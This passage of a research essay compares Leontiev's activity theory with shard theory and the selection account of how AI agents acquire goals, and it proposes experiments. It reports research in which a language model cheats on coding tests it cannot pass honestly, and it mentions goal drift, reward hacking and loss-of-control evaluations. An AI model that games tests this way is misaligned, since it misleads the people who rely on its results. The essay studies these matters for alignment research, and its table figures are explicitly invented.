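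Other people also have a larger part in Leontiev's account. In shard theory, a smiling adult rewards a baby much as juice does. In Leontiev's account, adults also give the child a position, with demands that continue after any particular reward has stopped. Rigoli and Lennon come closest to this, because their serf's place in society determines which rewards and punishments he receives. But obedience can become valuable to the serf without his understanding that he is a serf, whereas Leontiev thought that people's understanding of their position helped form their motives.

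Shard theory has the simpler explanation of some conflicts. The child who wept over the chocolate was calm until the experimenter came back into the room. Leontiev inferred that the motive concerning the experimenter ranked above the one concerning the reward. A shard theorist can explain the tears by the change of context alone, since an influence that formed in dealings with adults should be strongest when an adult is present. Showing that a hierarchy also exists would require a case where the higher motive wins even though the context favours the lower one, such as a child who leaves the object alone while nobody else is in the room.

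## Where the comparison between a child and a trained network fails

Shard theorists explain a baby's liking for juice and a network's learned goal in much the same way. Leontiev would not have accepted this, because he thought a machine cannot have motives. A child also differs from a network in its social life, the order in which it learns, how long it keeps learning, and its emotions. Each difference prevents us from drawing some conclusions about AI, but not others.

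### Whose aims a machine carries out

Leontiev set out his view of machines most fully in a 1972 essay, which appeared in Portuguese as *Automação e ser humano* (Leóntiev, 2022). He argued that an action becomes an operation with practice, as changing gear does for a driver. Once a child adds numbers only as a means of solving a larger problem, the addition reflects only relations between numbers, not the child's motives, so an engineer can write it as a formal procedure and build a machine to do it. Leontiev concluded that machines perform only operations. In his view, they have no motives and cannot set aims, and what they do has no sense for them.

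He did not think this put any kind of problem permanently beyond machines. Integral calculus was a creative triumph for Newton and Leibniz, and later became a routine technique. He expected people to hand over more and more of their thinking to machines as it became routine, and to move on to harder problems. He complained that enthusiasts boldly extrapolated the progress of machines while assuming that human thought would stand still.

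The argument works for a calculator, which can add because someone understood addition and formalised it, but not for the CoinRun agent. Training found that agent's behaviour without anyone first running to the end of the level with an aim in mind and writing down the procedure. Language models are a mixed case. They learned from the writing of people who were pursuing aims, but nobody first removed the aims and motives from the text. Leontiev's reason for thinking that only operations can pass to a machine therefore fails for trained networks, although this does not prove that they have motives.

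The essay also argues that every automatic system has a technical part and a human operator. If engineers replace the operator with a device, they can keep control only by making the whole system part of a larger one with a new human operator. The same happens at each further stage, so the human never disappears. But this argument describes what people must do to stay in control, and does not cover a machine they have lost control of. Leontiev mentioned such a "crazy" machine only as an exception, and his theory does not describe what it would pursue.

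Leontiev's view of machines survives only as a warning about personal sense. If a system steers towards an outcome across changed conditions, we cannot infer that the outcome matters to it in the way a good mark mattered to the crying schoolchild. But his view doesn't prevent us from finding out which outcome the system will steer towards when someone moves the coin.

### Tikhomirov and the Soviet debate

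Most Soviet scientists who discussed thinking machines agreed with Leontiev that a computer is a tool. Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, finds two arguments in many of their writings. One was that people create new ideas, while computers only reproduce existing patterns. The other was that human thinking is the product of many generations acting together, so neither brain chemistry nor its electronic imitation could explain it.

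The engineer Anatoly Dneprov made this case in a 1961 story. In a stadium, 1,400 young mathematicians pass ones and zeros to each other for several hours according to fixed rules. They then learn that they have translated a Portuguese phrase into Russian without knowing it. The organiser concludes that a machine made of unthinking parts cannot think either. The American philosopher John Searle made a similar argument famous in 1980 with his "Chinese room".

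The story shows that the parts need not understand what the whole is doing, but the whole may still have properties that the parts lack. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov argued in a lecture the same year that a system of very many elements, each doing only arithmetic, can acquire qualitatively new properties. He was sceptical about the machines of his day, but thought it wrong to avoid the question by saying that there is no dialectic in a machine.

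DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules of the game. Germogen Pospelov, who did the most to establish AI research in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wrote in 1985 that a chess tournament with a computer is really a tournament between programmers. That was fair when programmers wrote the rules for judging a position, but it describes AlphaZero poorly.

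Oleg Tikhomirov (1933–2001), a student of Luria and Leontiev, turned the general scepticism into a research programme. From the mid-1960s he compared human thinking with what programs did (Voiskounsky, 2013, *Psychology of computerization as a step towards the development of cyberpsychology*). He objected to theorists who wanted to replace people with problem-solving systems. The leading program of the time, the General Problem Solver, could solve puzzles and school mathematics but not problems from ordinary life.

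Tikhomirov thought that such programs left out emotion and the forming of new aims. *Contribution of Oleg K. Tikhomirov to the methodology, theory and experimental practice* (Babaeva, Berezanskaya and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments in which emotional arousal regularly came before a person found the solution to a problem. People could feel that they had the answer before they could state it. This did not happen when a problem required only a mechanical search through the alternatives. Tikhomirov inferred that emotion helps direct the search, whereas many psychologists had thought it only got in the way.

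His group also listed the ways people form aims while thinking. Someone may pick out an intermediate aim when an obstacle appears, reformulate an aim after an unexpected result, or adopt another person's demand by connecting it with a motive of their own. Tikhomirov thought creative work also produces new motives, and that the more it changes the person doing it, the more creative it is. In *On the trend of modern psychology of thinking*, published after both men had died, Tikhomirov and Brushlinskiy (2013) urge psychologists to study how new needs, motives and purposes arise, because they think AI models cannot capture the psychology of thinking.

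Other Soviet researchers wanted to fill the same gap. The contents list of IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1975), from a meeting in Tbilisi, puts a paper by Tikhomirov in the same section as one by Yuri Klykov and Veniamin Pushkin. Their paper, *Semantic Language and the Problem of Goal Formation Modelling in Human Thinking* (1975), proposed to model how people form goals independently and to use the model as a basis for autonomous machines. According to Babintseva, in *Rules of creative thinking*, Pushkin's experiments had convinced him that the Logic Theory Machine, an American program from the 1950s, did not capture how people think creatively.

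### Agents that choose their next task

The AI agents of 2026 make Voiskounsky's 2013 verdict on the comparison between people and machines look premature. He wrote that the comparison had lost some of its importance, and that Tikhomirov had proved more far-sighted than the visionaries he opposed. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described setting 16 copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a processor can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions they wrote about 100,000 lines of code, and the result could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

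Carlini let each copy choose its own problem instead of having a coordinating agent assign the work. Each copy looked at the state of the project, usually picked the most obvious next problem, and recorded its choice in a shared folder so that no other copy would take the same problem. Copies that got stuck kept notes on what they had tried and what remained to be done.

These agents picked out intermediate aims, changed them after failures and put them in order, all of which are on Tikhomirov's list. If an aim is an immediate target that guides what a system does next, some machines now set aims. A defender of Leontiev can reply that an aim has to be conscious. That may be right, but then we can no longer use the claim that machines never set aims to predict what they will be unable to do.

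All of these smaller aims served the one Carlini had given. He found that his tests had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. In this respect the agents were more like Leontiev's calculator than his crazy machine, since a person's aim still explained what the project was for. Nothing in the project suggests that any copy came to want good compilers for their own sake. An agent can form hundreds of aims during a long task without forming a motive, so skill at long tasks is not evidence of a shift of motive.

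### A place among other people

In *The Problem of Activity and Psychology*, Leontiev criticised a theory of human development that looks much like reinforcement learning from human feedback. The theory treats society as an outside environment to which a person must adapt, and holds that a person's activity forms through reinforcement, which may be as indirect as the verdicts of a group of "reviewers". Leontiev thought this left out the main point, that social conditions themselves contain motives, aims and means. A child can come to want things that school already offers, such as marks, subjects and a future trade, and does not arrive with private wishes that other people's approval then corrects.

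The raters who judge a language model's answers seem to have the limited role he criticised, since they affect training only through a score. One reply is that the model gets the rest of society from its training text. Kirtchik recounts that Yury Lotman, a Soviet scholar of signs and culture, argued in 1977 that a theory of artificial intelligence should start from culture, which he regarded as a collective consciousness, rather than the individual mind. Pretraining on a large collection of human writing comes close to this.

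A model that has read about pupils may know what marks mean to a schoolchild and still have no position comparable to the child's. Leontiev's schoolchild had to hand in homework the next day to a teacher who remembered the last piece, and the child's parents would hear about it. Starting school can reorganise a child's motives, but in Leontiev's account much of that change comes from the child's new position, so we should not expect a new stage of training to reorganise a model's motives in the same way.

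Training among other agents supplies some of what human feedback leaves out. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams. At each step, the hiders earned a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over walls with ramps, and the hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move. When they had little time to prepare, the hiders divided up the jobs and sometimes passed boxes to each other.

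A hider that moves a ramp out of reach while its teammate blocks a door is in much the same position as the beater in Leontiev's hunt. Moving the ramp achieves little unless someone else blocks the door, and both hiders receive the same reward, much as the beater gets a share of the meat. Leontiev thought that dividing labour in this way forced people to form a separate idea of each intermediate result, which became the aim of an action. The hiders did not need to form such an idea, because a policy-gradient update can strengthen the moves that put the ramp out of reach when the team is rewarded afterwards, whether or not the hider represents how its job helps the others.

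Division of labour is therefore not evidence that agents have aims in Leontiev's sense. Capable agents also don't always divide their work well as a team. When Carlini's 16 copies tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. He solved the problem himself by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so that different copies could look for bugs in different files. He also gave some copies special jobs, such as removing duplicated code.

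### Words before deeds

Leontiev thought that thinking grows out of practical activity. His example in *The Problem of Activity and Psychology* is finding out how springy an object is. A person has to press the object, so a psychologist who wants to explain the person's impression of it must also study the pressing. Leontiev held that language and its meanings guide thinking but do not start it, just as tools do not start work. He also held that aims have to be tried out in practice, and he quotes Hegel's remark that an individual cannot determine the goal of his acting "as long as he has not acted".

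A language model learns in nearly the reverse order from a child. By the time it first runs a program or answers a user, it has been trained on countless descriptions of people doing both. Pretraining on text does not meet two of the requirements for a mind that El Maouch and Jin listed before the current agents existed: that it be rooted in needs and desires, and that it depend on its surroundings through its senses and movements.

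Words can come before motives in children as well as in language models, which makes the contrast between them less sharp. Leontiev's schoolchild could explain that studying is a duty well before the idea had any effect on the child's homework. However, the child had spent years handling things and dealing with people before learning to talk about duty. Language models also get some practical contact with objects later, during reinforcement learning. A program that a model writes and runs may fail even if the model predicted it would work, and the model then has to change what it does. Leontiev thought this kind of resistance from an object was essential. The objection that words come before action does not apply to game-playing networks, which act from the beginning and have no words.

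For language models, the reversed order makes it hard to tell when a motive formed. When a child begins to care about marks, we can look for the experience that caused it. But if a model pursues some outcome after reinforcement learning, the reward may only have strengthened a pattern from pretraining. No reward is likely to have formed Claude Opus 4's wish to make paperclips, for example, so finding a goal after training does not show that the training produced it by anything like Leontiev's process. To show that, researchers need to test the same model before and after training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

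### Weights that stop changing

Doing homework changes a child, but helping with homework usually doesn't change a deployed language model, because its developers have stopped adjusting its weights. Tikhomirov judged how creative work is by how much it changes the worker. By that measure, such a model would never do anything creative, however original its output. This is a reason to separate the originality of the work from its effect on the worker. Leontiev's account concerns the effect on the worker, since he thought people acquire motives through what they do.

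Memory can partly make up for fixed weights, as it did in Jane Wang's recurrent networks. Carlini's agents started each session with no memory of earlier ones and relied on the notes and code they found in the project folder. A note can pass on an aim, such as repairing a particular fault. It could also say that clean code is worth having for its own sake, and the next copy might act on that. But the new copy would be following the note much as it follows a request. Later copies would lose the supposed motive if someone deleted the file, whereas a child who likes history does not need a written reminder to keep liking it.

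An agent's aims can also shift during a single long task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal, then put them in situations that favoured competing objectives. The best agent, built on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. This looks more like the momentum that Leontiev refused to call a motive than like a result gaining significance.

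Some developers do keep training a system on what it does in use. The company behind Cursor, a program for writing code, described one case in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Its model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

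0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion is worth making only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The company collected these results from users, updated the model with a policy-gradient method and released new versions several times a day.

Such a system does keep changing through what it does, but its history differs from a single child's. Thousands of programmers use copies of it, and an update combines their responses into a single change that every copy receives. One programmer's habits might lead the model towards a preference, but another's may cancel their effect. Leontiev traced a person's motive to that person's own life, whereas no single copy of the model has had the experiences that shaped it.

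For most deployed models, then, the counterpart of a child's development is training. A tester could watch a model with fixed weights for a year without seeing a means become a lasting motive, but this would not show whether means become motives while the weights are changing. If a deployed model does value some means for its own sake, the cause is its training or what it has been given to read, not its repeated use of that means since training.

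### Emotion as a signal

Leontiev treated emotions as signals of how the pursuit of a motive is going. The CoinRun agent's critic fits this description only loosely, not least because it plays no part in choosing moves after training. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported a closer match inside a language model in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026).

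Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experienced each of 171 emotions, and identified a pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The patterns responded to the meaning of a situation. For example, as the dose of a painkiller that a user mentioned taking became more dangerous, the fear pattern grew stronger and the calm pattern grew weaker. They also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The desperation pattern grew stronger as attempts failed, rose sharply when the model considered cheating, and subsided once a cheat had passed the tests.

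The patterns also affected behaviour. The model cheated more often when the researchers strengthened the desperation pattern and less often when they strengthened the calm one. Strengthening the desperation pattern sometimes increased cheating without any sign of emotion in what the model wrote. These results don't settle whether the model feels anything, but the patterns can be compared with Leontiev's account of what emotions do without answering that question.

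The desperation pattern performs part of the function he described, since it tracks how an effort is going and influences what happens next. It also fits a finding from Tikhomirov's group. Babaeva and colleagues report that people interested in a problem itself feel the strongest emotions when they succeed, while people working on it for some outside benefit feel them when they fail. By that rule, a model whose desperation mounts with each failed test is working to pass the tests. However, the experiment on the model was not designed to compare the two kinds of motive, and a strong response to failure doesn't show that the response to success would have been weaker.

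The child who cried over the chocolate offers a sharper contrast. He became upset only after breaking the rule had worked and the experimenter had praised him, whereas the model's desperation subsided once its cheat had worked. The cases are not strictly parallel, because nobody praised the model afterwards or offered it a reward for solving the task. But the child's tears were evidence of a second motive because they came when he had apparently succeeded, and the fall in the model's desperation gives no such evidence.

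The larger difference is that a signal of success or failure in the model may not be about the model's own success or failure. When Leontiev's student puts down the history book with regret, the regret is the student's own and is evidence of what the student wanted. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. If the model is writing a story, the patterns can follow a character's feelings and then return to the Assistant's. A strong desperation pattern is therefore not enough to show that the model has a frustrated motive, because the same pattern can appear when it writes about a programmer whose code keeps failing.

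## Predictions on which the accounts differ

Researchers who use activity theory do not expect it to predict much. Nardi, in *Activity Theory and Human-Computer Interaction*, recommends it to designers as a "powerful and clarifying descriptive tool" but not as a strongly predictive theory. Nardi also reports that an American journal rejected a set of papers on it, partly because nobody had yet shown its benefits in specific empirical studies. Halverson (2002), in *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*, separates a theory's power to describe from its power to persuade, to support inferences and to guide practice. She thinks activity theory has an advantage in persuasion because it names its concepts well. A name such as "motive" can help people notice a distinction they would otherwise miss, but it doesn't by itself let them predict what will happen.

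The theory can support predictions once someone supplies the motive. The main example in the formal logic of *A Knowledge Representation Perspective on Activity Theory* is a Swedish coffee break, in which a person who wants a sandwich must first open the fridge and get a plate. If we know that someone is having a coffee break and has opened the fridge, we can use the logic to infer which steps might come next. But the modeller has to write down the motive and its subgoals beforehand, so we cannot use the logic to predict which motives a person will acquire. Researchers lack this kind of prediction for AI systems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says it would be an important advance if a theory could predict from an agent's training which outcomes the agent will in effect try to bring about.

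### What Leontiev's account needs before it can predict

Nardi quotes the activity theorist Yrjö Engeström, who thought researchers must make the theory's concepts concrete for whatever they study. Doing this for a trained network requires four additions, none of them from Leontiev.

One adjustment in applying activity theory to AI is to drop the requirement of consciousness. Nardi holds that only humans have motives and consciousness, so a prediction about a network has to be about learned goals instead of motives in the full sense. Another adjustment is to treat training as the counterpart of activity, since most networks stop changing once training ends.

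To test the theory, researchers also need to measure a result's significance before training. Otherwise they could call a result significant only because it had become a goal, and no evidence could count against the theory. For a language model, they could check whether it treats the result as worth some effort when it advises other people.

Finally, researchers need a criterion for when a result has become a goal. One demanding criterion is that the AI keeps bringing about the result without reward while it is still learning, and finds another way when the usual one fails.

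A follower of Leontiev could blame any failed prediction on these additions. Researchers should therefore get agreement on them before they run an experiment.

### A note for the next programmer

Suppose researchers train copies of an AI agent to repair faulty programs, giving 1 point of reward when a repaired program passes its tests. The system accepts a repair only after the agent adds a line to a file. For half of the copies, the line is a note telling the next programmer what changed, and for the other half it is a colour name given on the task sheet. Each line takes one command and is not rewarded by itself, so both have the same connection with reward. Only the note, however, has a significance that the model learned in pretraining.

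Before training, the researchers make the line optional and deduct 0.1 points for writing it. The agent should usually leave out both lines. If it already writes the note despite the deduction, the note was a goal before the experiment began. Ideally, the agent recommends such notes to others but does not write them itself. The note would then be an understood motive but not yet an effective one, like the schoolchild's duty to study.

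Next, the researchers train every copy until it reliably writes its line. They then split each group in half. The system still requires the line from one half. It announces to the other half that it will accept repairs without the line, and a copy in that half loses 0.1 points for writing it. Training continues in all four groups.

This last stage has to be long, and every copy must sometimes leave out the line so that training can compare the two options. Suppose a copy still writes the line in 95% of tasks. Its reward is 0.9 with the line and 1 without it, or 0.905 on average, so the advantage is −0.005 for writing the line and 0.095 for leaving it out. Under the simple two-action rule from the first section, the average update against the line is only about a fifth as large as it would be if the copy wrote the line half the time. The researchers could speed this up by making the agent's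 choices more random.

In the final test, the researchers freeze the weights and tell every copy that the line is optional and that writing it carries a 0.1-point penalty. They also disable the usual command, so each copy has to find another way to write the line. They record how often each copy does so.

Leontiev's account, with the four additions, predicts that the note, but not the colour, will persist after its reward ends. In shard theory, the outcome depends on which computations were active before the reward. If the model attended equally to both lines, it should become equally attached to them, and the attachments should fade at a similar rate. The selection account predicts that both lines will nearly disappear where they reduce reward. Where the system still requires them, a tendency from pretraining might favour the note.

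The following percentages are invented. They give the share of test tasks in which the agent finds another way to write its line.

| Pattern | Note, reward kept | Note, reward withdrawn | Colour, reward kept | Colour, reward withdrawn | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 10 | 5 | Significance decides, as Leontiev's account predicts |
| B | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | Past reward decides, as shard theory predicts |
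| C | 70 | 3 | 30 | 2 | Present reward decides, as the selection account predicts |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | The line never became a goal |
| E | 70 | 69 | 70 | 68 | The last stage was probably too short to change anything |

The most useful comparison is between the two groups whose reward the researchers withdrew. In pattern A, the gap between them is 55 percentage points (60 − 5). The researchers should subtract any gap that existed before training. If the untrained agent wrote the note in 20% of tasks and never wrote the colour, training accounts for only 35 of the 55 points.

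Pattern B would count against Leontiev's account, because an arbitrary result would have become a goal as readily as a significant one. Pattern C would also count against it, because the note would have lasted only as long as its reward. Pattern A would count against the selection account if the last stage was long and the copies often tried leaving out the note.

Shard theory is harder to refute. A shard theorist could explain pattern A by saying that the model thought more about the note than about the colour, so reward strengthened more computations concerned with the note. The researchers could check how much each line figured in the model's written reasoning and internal activity before the reward, then compare copies in which the two lines figured about equally. If the note still lasted longer in those copies, shard theorists would have no ready explanation.

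### Familiar or significant?

The main confound is that a model may learn a familiar concept more easily. A language model has already been trained on many notes to colleagues and has computations that deal with them, so further training only has to strengthen those, while a rule about colours may need new ones. Pattern A could therefore appear even if significance had no effect.

The researchers could test the two accounts against each other by adding a familiar line with no significance, such as a date that nothing in the project uses, and an unfamiliar line with a good deal, such as an invented code. Training documents would teach the model that the code is the only way for the next programmer to find the repair. Leontiev's account predicts that the code will outlast the date, while ease of learning predicts the reverse. But the documents might teach the model about the code without making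 it matter, as may have happened with Jose and Stastny's documents on reward hacking. If the code did not last, we could not tell whether Leontiev was wrong or the documents had failed to make the code matter.

The persona account could also explain the notes, since a considerate assistant would write helpful ones. To test this, the researchers could replace the note with a line that raises the agent's place in a public ranking. The model has learned that people care about rankings, but a considerate assistant would not be especially likely to chase one. If the ranking line persisted as well as the note did, the Assistant's good character would be a less likely explanation.

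The closest evidence is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in small text grids. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always collected the key first. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still collected it in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

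Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the significance the model had already learned for keys was competing with the instruction to reach the goal. But the researchers had not trained the model on these grids, so the experiment does not show a new goal forming. They also compared the key only with an empty square, and a meaningless symbol in the same place might have attracted the model just as much.

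### The same act for different purposes

The teaching control and inoculation prompting did not isolate the effect of purpose, because the prompts also made the unwanted output more likely. A better experiment would use two prompts that ask for flawed code and raise its probability to the same level, say 0.90. In one prompt, the code would be for a security class, and in the other, for sabotaging a rival company. Researchers would train one model with each prompt, then test both models without the prompts on requests unrelated to code.

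On Leontiev's account, the sabotage model should be more willing to do harm. If both models were equally willing, that would count against his account. Shard theory makes nearly the same prediction, because such different prompts would almost certainly activate different computations before the reward. The results would count against shard theory only if the models came to differ even though their internal activity had been the same.

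The two accounts make different predictions if the model learns the purpose after it has written the code, since only Leontiev's easily allows an act to gain significance later. A language model processes text from left to right, so its computations while writing the code can't depend on a sentence that comes afterwards. If the reward is the same and training applies only to the code, the weights change in the same way whichever purpose follows. A purpose revealed afterwards therefore has no effect in this kind of training, and no experiment is needed to show this. It could matter only if the model went on to do similar things with the purpose still in its context, or if training also covered the later text.

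The selection account predicts little about two purposes that lead to the same code and the same score. To test the account, the researchers could give slightly more reward to code that suits one of them, for instance code with comments that a student would find useful. With enough training, the disposition that receives more reward should become dominant. If the other disposition still dominated, even though the model had often tried both, that would count against the selection account.

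### The same tasks in a different order

In the third experiment, two copies of a model learn the same two tasks in opposite orders, then practise a mixture of both until their scores stop improving. The mixed stage is necessary because networks often partly forget an earlier task while learning a later one, and this alone would make the copies differ. Brown and Young's agents had no such stage, so their results don't show whether the effects of order would have lasted.

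The selection account predicts that the copies will end up much alike if both have tried the same range of behaviour. Leontiev and shard theory both predict a lasting difference. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* concedes that such a difference would count against the selection account.

Leontiev's account and shard theory differ over which pairs of tasks should show an effect of training order. For Leontiev, an earlier activity matters most when it gives a later one its purpose. An agent that first learned to answer users' complaints might then treat program repairs as a way of helping those users, while an agent that learned repairs first might not. In shard theory, the order should matter whenever two tasks use the same computations, even if neither task is related to the other's purpose. Researchers could therefore compare pairs of tasks that share a purpose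 but few skills with pairs that share skills but no purpose. An order effect found only in the first kind of pair would favour Leontiev, and one found only in the second would favour shard theory.

### A routine that stops working

Leontiev writes in *The Problem of Activity and Psychology* that when conditions prevent people from using their established operations, an action may split into several actions, each with its own intermediate aim. With practice, these actions merge again. His evidence includes recordings of eye movements, which suggest that people write foreign words in much smaller units than words in their own language.

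To test this on a coding agent, researchers could wait until it saves files without mentioning that it is doing so, then disable the usual command. Leontiev's account predicts that saving will become an aim, so the agent should start to reason about how to save the file, compare ways of doing so and check the result. If training continues with a new command, this reasoning should get shorter again. It would count against the account if the agent switched smoothly to another method without ever treating saving as a separate problem, or if the reasoning stayed just as long after the new method had become routine.

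This experiment is a stronger test of Leontiev's account than of its rivals. Shard theory allows for both simple reflexes and influences that plan, so it could explain either an agent that keeps repeating the command that no longer works or one that looks for a replacement. It would have trouble only with an agent that found a replacement although its training had never rewarded a saved file or solving that kind of problem. The selection account predicts that the extra reasoning will disappear if it lowers reward and stay if it helps. Reasoning that grew longer under a steady penalty for length, without improving the results, would be evidence against that account.

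### Measuring a learned goal by its choices

All four experiments depend on finding out what an agent is pursuing. Its behaviour in training may not reveal this, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses.

The most direct method is to make two possible goals conflict and see which one the agent chooses. The 2025 article on the selection account describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An AI that wants reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train this tendency away, whereas an AI that wants to keep its influence after training should refuse.

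Choices can also reflect habits that have little to do with the goals offered. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested five models and found that most favoured easier goals more than people did and were more likely to repeat their previous choice. An agent might therefore keep writing the note because it had just written one. The researchers should make the options equally difficult and start each trial in a new conversation.

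*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests for each of five kinds of misaligned motive twice, once by looking at what a model openly expresses and once by placing it in a realistic situation where it has to decide. Both tests are meant to reveal the same underlying tendency. Disagreement between them would be more interesting for Leontiev's account, because a motive that a model expresses but does not act on may be "only understood" in Leontiev's sense.

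### Formal measures

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly an agent's choices indicate a goal. They calculate how much better we can predict the choices by supposing that the agent seeks a certain outcome than by supposing that it chooses at random. Since a goal-seeking agent may be more or less competent, they use whichever level of competence predicts its choices best.

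Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and knows where the cheese is. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of what the mouse does is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score for cheese is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the score measures only how predictable the choice is.

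They prove that if an agent's decisions can affect an end only through some means, the agent scores at least as high for the means as for the end. A mouse that can get cheese only by pressing a plate will score at least as high for pressing the plate as for getting the cheese, whichever it wants. The measure therefore can't show that Leontiev's shift has happened, with the means becoming an end, while the original end still depends on that means. In the experiment with the note, it would be useful only after the researchers had made the note optional.

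The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers choose to measure. If they consider only cheese, they may miss an agent whose goal is warmth. If they count the agent's own movements as possible goals, any agent that behaves the same way every time gets the maximum score, because its behavior itself counts as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that the calculation requires access to the environment and may be impractical in complex environments. They also note that two almost identical agents can get very different scores if one different move takes them into different surroundings.

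A low score may also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of each block. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm, and a model measures well enough to build towers of 18 cm, but its towers average 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Most of the models tested in early 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. They estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was part of a larger one.

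Everitt and colleagues also tried to gauge persistence by counting the measurements a model took before it stopped. They warn that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so this count does not distinguish deliberate effort from habit. The same problem would arise in the experiment with the disabled command, where an agent might try to save a file twenty times even if saving had not become its aim.

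Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and someone can always describe the goal more finely. This is a serious objection to assigning an agent one true goal, but less serious for the experiments described here, which compare groups of agents. Researchers can fix a list of possible goals in advance and use the same measure for every group. They can then find out whether the note outlasts the colour without deciding whether the agent wants this note, notes in general, or the next programmer's convenience.

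### Looking inside the network

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct how GPT-OSS-20B represented its grid. The best type identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually found the area around the goal, but often marked several neighbouring squares as well. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had looked as the probe reconstructed it. Many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were.

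The result also depends on when researchers probe the model. After the model had reasoned about its move, a probe predicted the next step correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before. But accuracy in reconstructing the grid fell from 75% to 60%, and predictions of five or more steps also became less accurate. In the experiment with the disabled command, researchers who probed only after the reasoning might miss an aim that was easier to detect before it.

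A probe can show that a network carries information about something without showing that the network pursues it. For example, an agent has to detect walls to avoid them. Rajcic and Søgaard point out a further problem, which is that probes for goals learn from examples someone has already sorted. In one study, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish networks that had received sparse rewards from networks that had received frequent ones, and they interpreted the difference as goal-directedness. The classifier may have detected some other effect of the reward schedule.

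Steering gives stronger evidence because researchers change the internal activity and then check the behaviour, as Turner's group did when it partly redirected the simulated mouse. In the experiment with the note, researchers could suppress the activity that represents the next programmer's need for the note. If the agent then stopped going out of its way to write notes but repaired programs as well as before, that activity probably helped cause the extra effort. They should also suppress unrelated activity to the same degree, to check whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

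A failure to change the behaviour would be harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues altered the activity that encoded the position of the agent or the goal. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer had no effect, although probes could decode the positions from one layer alone.
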